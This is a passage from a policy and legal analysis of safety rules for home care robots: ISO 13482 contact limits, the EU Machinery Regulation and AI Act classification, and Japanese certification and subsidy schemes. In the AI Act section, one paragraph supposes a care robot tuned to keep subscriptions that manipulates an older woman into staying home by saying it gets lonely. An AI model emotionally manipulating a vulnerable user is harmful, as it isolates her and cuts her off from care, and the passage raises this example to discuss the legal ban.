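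The second row matters for someone who spends much of the day in an armchair. If the chair stops her from moving backwards, her body behaves as if it had unlimited mass. Zanella and colleagues note that the specification's model has no adjustment for this case, and recommend a separate calculation for people who cannot recoil. If the arm keeps pushing after the first impact, the lower limit of 140 newtons also applies.

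The model has other weaknesses. The specification limits pressure as well as force, so the corner of a gripper may hurt someone at a speed that would be acceptable for a flat palm. The model's estimate of the robot's effective mass is also crude, because the true value changes with the position of the arm. In experiments that Zanella and colleagues cite, the estimate was often too cautious but occasionally not cautious enough.

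For older people, the greater problem is that pain does not reliably indicate injury. Someone with fragile skin may bleed from a contact that hardly hurts, and someone with nerve damage may not feel the contact at all.

### Children, heads and falls

Newer research has improved the data, but mainly for adults. Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, tested more than 100 people with a pendulum and a pressure probe between 2015 and 2019 and calculated limits for all 29 body locations. A project to replace the 2016 figures began in June 2025, according to the German standards body's entry for *Collaborative Safety*.

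A separate ISO draft for machinery in general, *Safety of machinery — Mechanical limit determination for physical contacts* (2025), covers only adults. It also excludes contact above the shoulders, which designers must prevent, and anything that happens after the first contact, such as a fall or a heart attack. The draft went back to its committee in February 2026.

The rule on shoulders makes sense in a factory, where everyone is roughly the same height. In the flat, an arm at the height of a standing adult's waist is level with the grandson's face. To rule out contact with heads, a designer would have to stop the arm whenever the boy came within reach.

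Engineers judge blows to the head with the head injury criterion, which comes from car crash testing. They fit a dummy's head with sensors and measure its acceleration *a* in multiples of gravity, *g*. They then find the interval, usually up to 15 milliseconds, that gives the highest value of:

HIC = (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × (average *a* from *t*₁ to *t*₂)^2.5

An average acceleration of 50 *g* over 15 milliseconds gives a score of about 265, while 100 *g* over the same time gives 1,500. Doubling the acceleration raises the score almost sixfold, while doubling the duration only doubles it. American car safety rules set the limit at 700 for an average man and 570 for a three-year-old. The criterion does not account for head rotation, which can also injure the brain.

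In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children when colliding with personal mobility devices and service robots* (*Scientific Reports*, 2022), Paez-Granados and Billard drove a service robot into an adult dummy and a child dummy at 3.1 metres per second, about the speed of a slow run. For the child, the measurements implied a 14% risk of serious injury to the head, 20% to the neck and 50% to the chest. For the adult, the main danger was a broken shin bone, with a risk of 33%. Falling to the ground also posed a risk of severe head injury for both adult and child.

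The two researchers calculated that keeping the impact speed below 1.5 metres per second, or adding absorbent material, would bring the risks below 5%. That speed is more than three times the 0.42 metres per second in the child example above, because the crash tests concern serious injury and the contact model concerns pain. The speed of 3.1 metres per second is high for a living room, but ISO 13482 covers robots that travel at up to 20 kilometres per hour (5.6 metres per second).

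These tests still do not represent the example robot's intended user, a woman of 84. An adult crash dummy does not have her bones, and it cannot show how easily she loses her balance. If she topples and her head drops freely from 1.5 metres, it reaches the floor at about 5.4 metres per second, more than eight times the permitted speed of the arm. A push that meets every limit on pain could therefore kill her. To protect her, the manufacturer has to keep the robot from bumping into her at all while she is standing, with the contact limits as a backup.

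### Lifting a person

Unlike a collision, lifting requires the robot to press hard on the body. A woman of 60 kilograms weighs about 590 newtons, twice the impact limit for the chest. A sling holds her safely because it spreads this force over a large area. The main dangers are slipping, pressure on one spot, and skin tearing when fabric drags across it.

ISO's robot standards offer little guidance on lifting people. Most transfer robots are medical devices and so fall outside ISO 13482. The 2024 draft includes an annex on lifting loads, but it concerns wearable robots. It may therefore give more guidance on protecting the joints of a care worker who wears a powered brace than on protecting the resident she is lifting. The draft on machinery contact has a short clause on contact to lift or move a person, but again only for adults. Designers of transfer robots can turn to ISO 10535, a standard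 for patient hoists, although it is intended mainly for devices that a carer controls throughout the lift.

Stopping safely is also harder for a lifting robot. A fetching robot that detects a fault can usually cut the power to its motors, but a robot holding a woman above her bed must keep holding her, and someone must then be able to lower her without its help.

### Robots that fall when the power goes

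Legged robots have a similar problem because they need power to stay upright. If someone presses the emergency stop on a walking humanoid, it may collapse onto them. A 30-kilogram humanoid with its centre of mass 90 centimetres above the floor releases about 265 joules when it falls. In the contact model, a person's chest has absorbed 1.6 joules when the force on it reaches the 280-newton limit. Only part of the fall's energy would reach someone underneath, but even a hundredth of the total would be enough to exceed the limit.

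ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is the first standard specifically for such machines. It reached the committee draft stage in June 2026. Novanta, a parts manufacturer in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the standard is unlikely to appear before mid-2028.

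Even then it will cover only workplaces that the public cannot freely enter. For homes, ISO's draft refers readers to ISO 13482. The second edition has clauses on stability, including stability after a collision, but it is organised around stationary, mobile and wearable robots in general. Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards overlook dynamic stability, emotional influence and untrained users.

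A humanoid can reduce the danger by crouching or sitting down before it switches off, but this requires power and working balance control, and in many humanoids a trained policy provides that control. Manufacturers of wheeled robots can often leave the trained model out of the safety case by adding a simple limiter that stops the motors. Stopping the motors of a walking robot makes it fall, so its manufacturer has to show that the trained policy itself is reliable. For a home with a small child or a frail adult, the safety of a wheeled robot is at present much easier to justify.

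### Lee's criticism of the revision

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision of ISO 13482 neglects the hardest problem. In an interview with IEEE Spectrum, *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that a robot's safety is not fixed, because people and robots continually change each other's behaviour. For example, if a robot hesitates at a doorway, a person may hurry through ahead of it. The robot then has to react to someone moving faster and less steadily than before.

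Lee accepts that the standard recognises some of these hazards, such as unpredictability and wrong decisions, but objects that it has no binding criteria or test methods for them. Someone must also decide whose way of walking counts as normal and how much risk is acceptable, which he regards as value judgements. Yet the older people who will live with the robots are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard.

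The 2024 draft has a section on verification for most hazards, including autonomous decisions, and an annex with a method for testing braking distance. IEEE Spectrum's own summary is therefore too sweeping in describing the revision as setting no limits and proposing no testing methods for human-robot collaboration. Lee's narrower claim about hazards that arise between person and robot is much harder to rebut.

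The committee has a reasonable defence. ISO has no enforcement power, so that job falls to governments. A numerical limit can also do harm when nobody has good data to base it on. If the standard capped conversation at two hours a day, a manufacturer could meet the cap and claim to have dealt with emotional dependence, although no evidence supports that number. Requiring a risk assessment at least makes each company think about its own robot and users, and it also works for robots that nobody had imagined when the standard was written.

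This defence is a good reason not to set limits yet, but a weak reason not to require testing. The committee could require manufacturers to test their robots with older people who walk unsteadily or have poor memories, and to record the results, without setting a pass mark. These trials would also produce the data needed to set limits later. Inviting older people's organisations to comment, as ISO commonly does with interested groups, is no substitute for such trials, because few of these organisations can afford to send someone to several days of technical meetings.

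China's government is less willing to wait. On 2 December 2026, Xinhua reported in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that the industry ministry was seeking comments on plans for a mandatory standard on the ethical design of humanoids, along with eight others on subjects such as mechanical and electrical safety. Under the plan, a humanoid would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot, get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact, and have a single control that switches off its emotional mode. It would not be allowed to encourage emotional dependence, and manufacturers would have to limit "excessive" emotional companionship. A tester could easily check for the reminder and the switch, but the announcement includes no measure of excessive companionship.

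## EU machinery law and the AI Act: what must be shown before sale

From 20 January 2027, Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation will require manufacturers to follow a few rules on how a machine interacts with the people around it, though EU law has nothing as specific as the standard China is planning. Dealers may keep selling robots that were placed on the market under the older directive before that date. The annex does not apply to household appliances, so the example robot is assumed not to be one.

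Annex III begins with the manufacturer's risk assessment, which must include hazards that the manufacturer can foresee, at the time of sale, from an "intended evolution" of the robot's behaviour. The essential health and safety requirements that follow are mandatory, but if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective, the manufacturer must come as close as it can. Manufacturers of robots with trained models will probably rely on this allowance.

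### Control systems and records

Under section 1.2.1 of the annex, faults in the control system, errors in its logic, foreseeable human mistakes and foreseeable malicious attacks must not lead to a hazardous situation. An engineer can show this for a simple speed limiter but not for the example robot's trained control policy, so the manufacturer will argue that the limiter keeps the policy's errors from creating a hazardous situation.

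Three further requirements apply to machinery with "self-evolving behaviour", the regulation's undefined term for behaviour that machine learning can alter. The machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The control system must record data on its safety software's decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

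Mahler points out that users, more than manufacturers, usually decide which jobs a robot does and in which rooms, so a manufacturer may struggle to define the task and space in advance. If a humanoid is sold to do any household chore, the "defined task" would hardly limit what it does in the home.

The recording duty covers only software that performs a safety function. Suppose the example robot has a person detector, a trained model that finds people in the camera image and stops the wheels and arm when someone is too close. If the detector misses the woman as she bends to pick up a slipper and the base knocks her over, the record should help an investigator work out what the detector registered just before the collision. The duty does not cover what the robot said to her or why it chose one box of tablets over another.

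All machinery, whether or not it uses machine learning, must also log interventions and any safety software uploaded after sale, and keep the log for five years after each upload. Both kinds of record are kept "exclusively" to show a national authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine complies. The regulation therefore gives the daughter no right to see them, although Mahler notes that other laws might require disclosure.

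### Communication and psychological stress

Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, contains the regulation's only rule on how a robot should communicate. Where relevant, the manufacturer must adapt a self-evolving machine to respond to people "adequately and appropriately", through words, gestures, facial expressions or movement. The machine must also tell its operators, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why.

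"Operator" here means anyone who installs, runs, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine, not the family or care home as such. A woman who asks her robot for tea is arguably operating it. But if a nurse starts a transfer robot to lift a resident in a sling, only the nurse is the operator. The robot would have to explain its next movement to the nurse, while the resident is entitled only to an "appropriate" response. Mahler suggests that robots may need to communicate differently with other groups, such as patients and family members. The simplest improvement would be to require care robots to give an explanation to anyone they are about to touch.

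The same section requires manufacturers to minimise psychological stress, but again only for operators. Section 1.3.7 is broader, requiring manufacturers to adapt their measures against dangerous contact and interaction-related psychological stress to situations where people and machines share a space or interact. Mahler concludes that the risk assessment must cover more than physical health, since a robot's height alone might intimidate a patient, a child or an older person.

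That improves on the directive, but section 1.3.7 is about moving parts. It clearly covers a woman who is afraid of the robot's arm, but hardly one who withdraws from her friends because she prefers the robot's company, since no moving part has caused the harm. A market surveillance authority could try to use the general duty to reduce hazards, which the annex defines as potential sources of "injury or damage to health", but it would have to show that the withdrawal had damaged her health.

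The regulation also has rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which Mahler describes as machinery that can ensure its own safety functions without an operator. Such a machine must either stay within a set zone or detect obstacles, and it must let a human supervisor stop it, start it or move it to a safe state remotely. According to Mahler, the regulation does not settle when someone must be supervising. The example robot could therefore have a working remote stop button on the daughter's phone that she cannot use during a meeting because the phone is switched off.

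### When a notified body must take part

Part A of the regulation's Annex I lists six categories of product that a notified body must help to assess, and two of them concern machine learning. One covers self-evolving safety components sold separately, such as a person detector. The other covers machinery with a self-evolving safety system built in, but the notified body then assesses only that system. It could approve the example robot's person detector without examining the gripper.

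The manufacturer can choose one of three procedures. In the first, the notified body examines the design, and the manufacturer then ensures that every robot it makes matches the approved type. In the second, the notified body assesses the manufacturer's quality system for design and production. In the third, the notified body checks each machine individually, which makes sense mainly for one-off equipment.

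A category belongs in Part A if it poses a serious inherent risk and there is another reason for caution, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks. Both of these reasons currently apply to learned safety functions. If good standards appear, the Commission could move the category to Part B, which allows self-assessment under them.

Part B of the annex includes "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons", whatever technology they use. This seems to mean devices that suppliers sell separately, because only Part A explicitly lists built-in systems. So a manufacturer that builds its own conventional laser scanner into its robot can probably assess the whole robot without a third party.

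### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

The example robot's person detector learned from labelled pictures of people, and it does not keep learning in the flat. Engineers call such a model frozen because its internal numbers stay the same until the manufacturer sends an update. Whether a frozen model has "self-evolving behaviour" determines whether the manufacturer needs a notified body and whether the robot must record its safety decisions and explain its planned actions.

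The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" favours a narrow reading that covers only models that keep learning after sale, because a model with fixed parameters does not evolve. The surrounding provisions support this reading. The risk assessment must consider how behaviour will evolve over the machine's life, and section 1.2.1 forbids hazardous changes that a machine makes to its own settings during a "learning phase". Mahler also treats self-evolving behaviour as self-learning, and his main practical concern is that behaviour learned later may go beyond what the manufacturer assessed.

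The testing company Intertek (2025) argues for a broad reading, in which the regulation applies to systems that can behave in ways they learned, whenever the learning took place. A pre-trained neural network would count even if it never changed again, because it responds to situations that no engineer wrote rules for. The compliance company IBF Solutions also reads the "self-evolving" wording as the regulation's definition of AI in general.

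Intertek sells AI assessments, so it would gain from the broad reading, but the argument has merit. The regulation's recital 54, which Mahler quotes, justifies the stricter rules by citing "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity". A frozen detector depends on its training data and is as hard to inspect as one that keeps learning. The narrow reading would also leave the category almost empty, because few manufacturers would let a safety function retrain itself in a customer's home, especially when section 1.2.1 already forbids any resulting change that could be hazardous.

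The narrow reading of "self-evolving" fits the text better, but the broad one better fits the reasons for the rule, so a court could reasonably choose either. A manufacturer can still fairly object to a costly duty that depends on a meaning few engineers would recognise. The Commission's guidance on AI safety functions, which is unfinished, may determine what companies do in practice. Until then, a cautious manufacturer should ask a notified body to examine any trained detector on which a person's safety depends.

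### What changed in July 2026

The same question affects how the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies. The Act places most of its product safety duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. Second, that law must require a third party to assess the product.

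The second condition also covers products that a manufacturer may assess alone only if it applies harmonised standards, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A learned person detector that a supplier sells separately would therefore be high-risk whichever part of the machinery annex it belonged to. A frozen detector that the robot's manufacturer built in would be high-risk only on the broad reading of "self-evolving".

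The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by Section A of its Annex I. Almost none of them apply to products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, where the law for each sector is supposed to include equivalent requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B on 27 July 2026.

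To replace the duties that no longer apply directly, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. It will do so through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers given to it by Parliament and the Council. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and "reflect" the relevant parts of the AI Act:

- the technical requirements, which include risk management, the quality of training data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity;
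- a quality management system and the keeping of logs;
- monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

The list omits a duty in Article 25 of the AI Act that would help robot manufacturers. A company that supplies an AI model for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. The Commission does not have to copy this duty into machinery law, so a manufacturer that buys its model from a developer may have to negotiate for the same access.

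Until machinery law has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. A high-risk system that meets them is presumed to conform with Annex III's requirements on high-risk AI. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, confirms that no harmonised AI standards for machinery were available in August.

### What counts as a safety component

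The Digital Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now counts as performing a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The provider, the company that develops the AI system or sells it under its own name, determines that purpose. A recital excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience.

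The definition still includes any component whose failure or malfunction endangers health and safety, whatever its purpose, and the new Article 6(1b) confirms this. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the high-risk rules for such a component by describing its software as a convenience, although that recital, read alone, would allow it. The practical change is modest because the European Commission had already interpreted the old definition in much the same way in draft guidelines two months earlier.

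In the draft's example, AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide, even though its purpose is to save energy. Software that only adjusts the heating schedule is not a safety component, because its failure would leave someone cold or with a higher bill. Failure includes wrong outputs as well as breakdowns, and the danger must be more than theoretical. Harm to mental health also counts, but the draft's example is a severe one, psychological trauma that significantly affects a person's ability to carry out ordinary tasks.

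The example robot's person detector is clearly a safety component. Its purpose is to prevent injury, and the draft lists a very similar system, a camera that detects people near an industrial robot and makes the robot slow down or stop.

### The model that fetches her tablets

The general-purpose model that plans the robot's actions is harder to classify. Suppose the woman takes her heart tablets at eight, forgets, and asks for them again at nine. The model sends the robot to fetch the box, and she takes a second dose.

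The manufacturer sold the robot to fetch objects, give reminders and make conversation, so the stated purpose is assistance. If an advertisement promised that the robot "makes sure she never takes too much", preventing an overdose would become part of the intended purpose, and the robot might also become a medical device.

Even without that promise, the model can be a safety component because its failure can endanger the user. It probably is one if its decision alone is enough for the robot to hand the woman the box, since a second dose of some heart medicines can put a frail person in hospital. The manufacturer could argue that nothing failed because she asked for a box and the robot brought it. That argument is reasonable if the robot had no information about her medicines, but weak if it had reminded her to take the tablets an hour earlier.

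A medicine cupboard that the robot cannot open, or a simple rule against a second delivery on the same morning, would stop the planning model's mistake from affecting her. The model might then no longer be a safety component. The law therefore has the advantage of giving the manufacturer a reason to adopt the safer design.

But a safety component is high-risk only if the law also requires a third-party assessment, and it probably does not require one for the planning model. Part A of the machinery annex covers machine learning that ensures a safety function. The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure, and deciding what to fetch does not serve one.

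Under the AI Act, whether a safety component is high-risk depends on whether the *product* needs a third-party assessment. If the person detector needs one, someone could argue that the robot as a whole meets this condition, and that every safety component in it is therefore high-risk, including the planning model. The machinery annex weakens this argument considerably, because it requires the assessment of built-in learning systems "in respect only of those systems". Lawmakers presumably added this limit so that one learned component would not subject the whole machine to outside assessment.

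A notified body might examine the model that stops the robot from bumping into the woman, but probably nobody outside the company has to examine the model that could make the robot bring her a second dose. The manufacturer must still ensure, through its own checks, that errors in the control system do not create hazards.

### AI Act duties that still apply

Parts of a robot can remain under the AI Act after the move to Section B. The amended Article 2(2) limits the Act's application only for AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) and related to Section B products. For those systems, little of the Act applies beyond the classification rule, provisions on testing and some final provisions. The Act applies in the normal way to a conversation model that is not high-risk under Article 6(1).

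Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system's purpose or effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Suppose a manufacturer tunes a care robot's model to keep subscriptions going, and the robot starts telling an older woman that it gets lonely when she goes out. She stops going to her day centre, where she got her only hot meal. The ban could apply even if nobody at the company intended this.

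A violation would be difficult to prove, because an authority would have to show that the robot exploited the user's dementia or age, that it materially changed the user's behaviour, and that significant harm was likely. A robot that flatters the user a little every day and makes them slightly more dependent each month would probably be legal.

Article 50 requires providers to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the July changes did not postpone it. A wheeled robot is obviously a machine, but it may be less obvious whether its voice comes from an AI model or a remote worker.

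The Act requires that people receive this information no later than their first interaction with the system. That does little for someone who soon forgets it. According to a recital, providers should take account of age and disability when a system is intended for vulnerable groups, which supports repeating the message. China's planned duty to keep reminding people is clearer on this point.

Other duties under the AI Act depend on what the robot does and who uses it. If the robot infers its user's emotions from their face or voice, that function is on a separate list of high-risk uses in Annex III. Article 2(2) does not limit the duties for uses on this list, and they apply directly from 2 December 2027, except for systems that pose no significant risk. The manufacturer might therefore have to meet the full high-risk requirements for the emotion-recognition software, but not for the model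 the robot uses to fetch tablets. Care homes that use AI must also take steps to improve their staff's understanding of it, although the July changes removed any duty to ensure a sufficient level. Families have no such duty, because the Act does not cover purely personal use.

Read literally, Article 2(2) would also exempt the planning model from Articles 5 and 50 if an authority decided it was high-risk, even though the same model talks to the woman. A more dangerous system would then face fewer legal limits on manipulating her. A court could avoid this by treating conversation and planning as separate AI systems that share a model, but the legislators would have done better to keep both articles in force for all machinery.

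### Toys, medical devices and radio equipment

The laws on toys, medical devices and radio equipment remain in Section A, so from 2 August 2028 the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply directly to products under these laws if their AI is high-risk. The second condition, third-party assessment, works differently under each law.

| Type of robot | Source of the high-risk rules | When its AI is high-risk | Example |
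|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Machinery Regulation, once amended | It is a safety component, and the regulation lists it for special assessment | Built-in person detector: only if "self-evolving" |
| Toy | AI Act | It is a safety component, even if the manufacturer may assess the toy alone by using standards | Talking companion: possibly |
| Medical device | AI Act | It is a safety component or a device itself, and a notified body must take part | Class I bed-transfer robot: normally no |
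| Radio equipment | AI Act | Hardly ever | Housekeeping humanoid that counts as an appliance: no |

The requirements for an AI toy depend mostly on whether its AI is a safety component. The European Commission's draft excludes software that recommends music, but includes a talking companion's AI if a bad answer could endanger a child, for example by explaining how to light a match. The companion's manufacturer could still assess the toy without an outside body, but only by applying the relevant toy standards and harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

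A class I bed-transfer robot normally doesn't need assessment by a notified body, so even AI that controls how it lifts a person would not be high-risk under Article 6(1). Software that advises on a resident's medication dose usually does need that assessment, so it would be high-risk.

Radio equipment law lets manufacturers assess safety without a notified body, even if they do not apply harmonised standards. The law sometimes requires outside assessment for other reasons, such as radio interference, but under the new Article 6(1c) of the AI Act, an assessment required solely for risks unrelated to health and safety does not make a product high-risk. A humanoid that qualifies as a household appliance would therefore avoid both Annex III of the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's high-risk rules for product safety. Articles 5 and 50 of the AI Act would still apply.

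The duties for Section A products may also become lighter. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equivalent protection, so that manufacturers need not also meet the matching AI Act requirements. Products already on sale may be exempt from the new duties. For example, a manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk toy before August 2028 may keep selling identical units afterwards, as long as the design does not change significantly.

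### The gap until August 2028

The Machinery Regulation will apply for just over 18 months before the new AI requirements must be in place. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object to this on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, training data or model was at fault.

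Their main complaint is that nobody knows how the Commission will carry each safeguard into machinery law, or whether some will become weaker in the process. They argue that AI Act standards can help in the meantime, but that a standard can only explain how to meet a legal requirement, not create one. They also fear that narrowing the definition of "safety component" any further could remove AI-supported braking from the high-risk rules. They want the Commission to act well before the deadline and to publish a timetable.

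The European Parliament and Council said they made the change mainly because applying both laws to the same machine could create overlapping duties, and because the machinery sector is distinctive enough to need its own rules. They postponed the high-risk duties for all products because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, and complying without them would have been much more expensive. They also say the new machinery requirements must give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

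The overlap is real but fairly small, so the unions have the better argument on this point. Mahler had already found two duplicated duties, on human oversight and on records. For example, machinery law requires a robot to keep safety data for a year, while the AI Act requires logs of events for at least six months. EUROGIP expects manufacturers to save work by doing one conformity assessment instead of two, but the AI Act already let them assess a built-in safety component under the machinery procedure, with the AI requirements added. The July law's recitals describe the Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them" and list ways to combine the paperwork.

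Their claim that machinery law has no equivalent AI-specific obligations is less convincing. Section 1.2.1 limits what self-evolving machines may do and requires them to record safety decisions, and a notified body must assess their safety functions. But on the narrow reading of "self-evolving", none of this applies to a frozen model, so the forklift in their example could lawfully keep no record of its safety decisions.

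The July law also caused less of the delay than the unions suggest. Under the original timetable, the AI Act's high-risk duties for machinery would have started in August 2027, about six months after the Machinery Regulation. The change added one year, the same delay as for toys and medical devices, which did not move to Section B.

The requirement on training data is probably the most serious loss for care robots during the gap. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to use training and test data that meet set quality criteria, and the Machinery Regulation has no comparable rule. A person detector trained mostly on pictures of standing adults may work well in a showroom but fail to recognise a woman lying on the bathroom floor. A careful manufacturer would check for this in its risk assessment. In 2027, a notified body could ask about it but would have no specific rule on training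 data to enforce.

The gap could also last longer than planned. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within two months, or four if either extends the period. The July law has no fallback if the Commission misses the deadline or if Parliament or the Council blocks its rules. Machinery would remain in Section B, and the AI Act's own high-risk requirements would not start to apply in the meantime.

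## Certification outside the European Union

Japan, the United States, China and South Korea do not require the manufacturer of a home care robot to declare that the whole machine meets every safety law. They rely more on voluntary certificates, subsidy conditions and action after an accident. Three of the four require certificates for toys, so a toy robot often faces stricter checks than a robot that cares for a frail adult.

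| Scheme | Compulsory? | Who examines the robot | What it covers | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: ISO 13482 certificate | No | A certification body | The safety of one model | Depends on the contract and follow-up checks |
| Japan: TAIS listing | Only for a subsidy | An expert committee | Whether the device fits a subsidised category | Every March, unless the company renews it |
| US: UL 3300 certificate | No | A testing company | The safety of the robotic functions | No fixed date, but factory inspections must continue |
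| US: children's product certificate | Yes | A laboratory that the regulator accepts | Children's safety rules | New tests every one to three years |
| China: CCC certificate for electric toys | Yes | A body that the state designates | Toy safety standards | After five years |
| South Korea: KC confirmation for toys | Yes | A laboratory that the state designates | Toy safety standards | After five years |

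### Japan's robot safety centre

Japan began certifying care robots because companies were afraid to sell them. According to a research summary published by Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府), the market had not started because no country had clear safety standards for such robots and one accident could ruin a company's reputation. In December 2010, the state research institute AIST opened a robot safety centre in Tsukuba, north-east of Tokyo. Its staff can crash robots into dummies, test the robots' durability on tracks and check their electronics for interference. The national project behind the centre also drafted the text that became ISO 13482.

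The Japan Quality Assurance Organization (JQA), a private certification body, issues the certificates, and the Japanese Cabinet Office has published an outline of the procedure. In the first phase, JQA assesses how the manufacturer manages its design work, then examines the risk assessment and the design. In the second phase, it checks quality control at the factory and has the product tested. After a review, it decides whether to grant a licence, and it keeps checking the product under a contract.

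Panasonic's Resyone, a bed that splits into a wheelchair, was among the first robots certified to ISO 13482. In November 2014, CYBERDYNE (2014) announced that two versions of its powered lumbar brace, HAL, had received the first certificates for wearable robots for workers and caregivers. AIST counted only seven certified robots by about 2015, and four of the companies had begun selling theirs. That count is too old to show how many certified robots are on sale today. A current total would have to combine the records of many companies, because foreign testing companies now also offer ISO 13482 certification and ISO itself issues no certificates.

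### One certificate in detail

On 8 July 2015, JQA certified the Robot Assist Walker RT.1, a motorised walking aid for outdoor use made by the Japanese company RT.Works. JQA and the Japan Automobile Research Institute (JARI), which helped AIST run the Tsukuba centre, jointly announced the certification in JARI's *移動支援機器(屋外型)第1号 ISO 13482に基づく移動型ロボットの認証* (2015).

According to the announcement, JQA evaluated the walker's safety against ISO 13482 using test results from Tsukuba. JARI's *Robot safety test*, a current list of services, includes tests of low-speed collisions with a wall and a dummy, stability, running on slopes, drops and water resistance. Several of these would suit an outdoor walker, but the announcement does not list the tests RT.1 underwent.

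The certificate covers a "mobile servant robot", which is surprising because the standard's physical assistant type seems to fit a powered walking aid better. The announcement identifies the hardware only by its model name and gives no software version or expiry date. A buyer would need to see the certificate and its technical annexes to check whether the walker in the shop is the one JQA assessed.

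AIST, JARI and JQA had all worked on the standard and on methods of certifying robots to it, and RT.Works' products were among the examples they used to develop those methods. AIST advised on the design, JARI gave safety advice and ran tests, and JQA made the decision. This overlap was probably unavoidable with so few experts in the field, and giving the decision to a separate organisation was a real safeguard. But JQA judged the company's robot by methods that the robot had been used to help develop, so the certificate was less independent than the term "third party" suggests.

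JARI and JQA argue that certification reassures users by objectively proving that a robot meets international safety requirements. This argument has some merit. RT.1, a motorised walker, would probably be a class I medical device in the EU, where the manufacturer could assess it alone, so it received more outside scrutiny in Japan than EU law would normally require.

A buyer could read too much into an ISO 13482 certificate. A woman choosing a robotic walker for her mother may take the certificate as proof that the walker prevents falls, although the standard mainly concerns hazards that the robot itself creates. A certified walker could support her mother no better than an ordinary frame. She may also assume that the testers tried it with people who forget to use the brake, or that a rival product with the same certificate passed the same tests, although manufacturers choose their own tests.

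Care homes are better placed to ask manufacturers about testing. ISO's (2020) report on test methods is intended for purchasers and regulators, among others, so a home could ask which of those tests the manufacturer ran, at what speed and on which software version. The software version matters most for machines like the example robot, which would have received nine updates by December if a laboratory had certified it in March.

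Some certificates cover only part of a robot. Panasonic (2019) announced third-party certification of a safety control system that prevents collisions, monitors speed and detects faulty sensors. The certificate was for IEC 62061, a standard for the reliability of machine controls, but the announcement also discusses ISO 13482 at length. A hurried reader could easily conclude that a complete robot had passed ISO 13482.

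### Subsidies that do not depend on safety certificates

For most Japanese care providers, whether a device is on the subsidy list matters more than whether it has a safety certificate. Under the health ministry's *介護テクノロジー導入支援事業実施要綱* (2026), which sets the rules for the main subsidy scheme, prefectures pay at least half the cost of a device. They pay at least three-quarters if the provider meets further conditions, such as promising to pass any financial gains on to staff as wages.

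The device must be listed as care technology in TAIS, a product database run by the Techno-Aids Association, a public-interest foundation. The provider must also declare that it is working on information security, submit a plan for improving its work and report the results for three years. Residential homes must have a committee that considers residents' safety. Meeting these conditions does not certify the device as safe.

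TAIS listing is a form of approval, but mostly of a device's function. A committee of outside experts examines each application and may re-examine a product if doubts arise about its safety or effectiveness, according to the health ministry's briefing. Companies pay ¥11,000 to register and ¥6,600 per product for the first year, and half as much for each renewal. 群馬県's *「TAIS」に掲載される介護テクノロジーの判断基準* gives the committee's criteria for outdoor walking aids. The aid must have at least four wheels and a manual brake, carry luggage, push uphill and brake downhill. It must also fit in an ordinary car and survive being left out in the rain. The brakes matter for safety, but checking that a walker has them is much easier than testing whether they hold on a wet slope with a tired user.

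The city of Kawasaki's own scheme has a similar weakness. Its call for applications (川崎市, 2026) requires manufacturers to supply a video of the product in use and proof of liability insurance or something similar. They must submit safety test results from a public laboratory only if they have had such tests done. Approval makes the product eligible for a city subsidy and lets the company use the city's logo, which also appears in TAIS.

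Requiring ISO 13482 certificates for everything in the scheme would be a mistake. The cost could drive out small manufacturers, and certification would make little sense for the bed sensors and record-keeping software that make up much of the scheme. The objection is weaker for machines that lift people, because the state already subsidises each one and outside safety tests would add little to the price when a manufacturer sells hundreds. A government working paper from April 2026, included in the ministry's briefing, lists the classification of safety standards and responsibility for accidents between robots and care recipients as unresolved problems.

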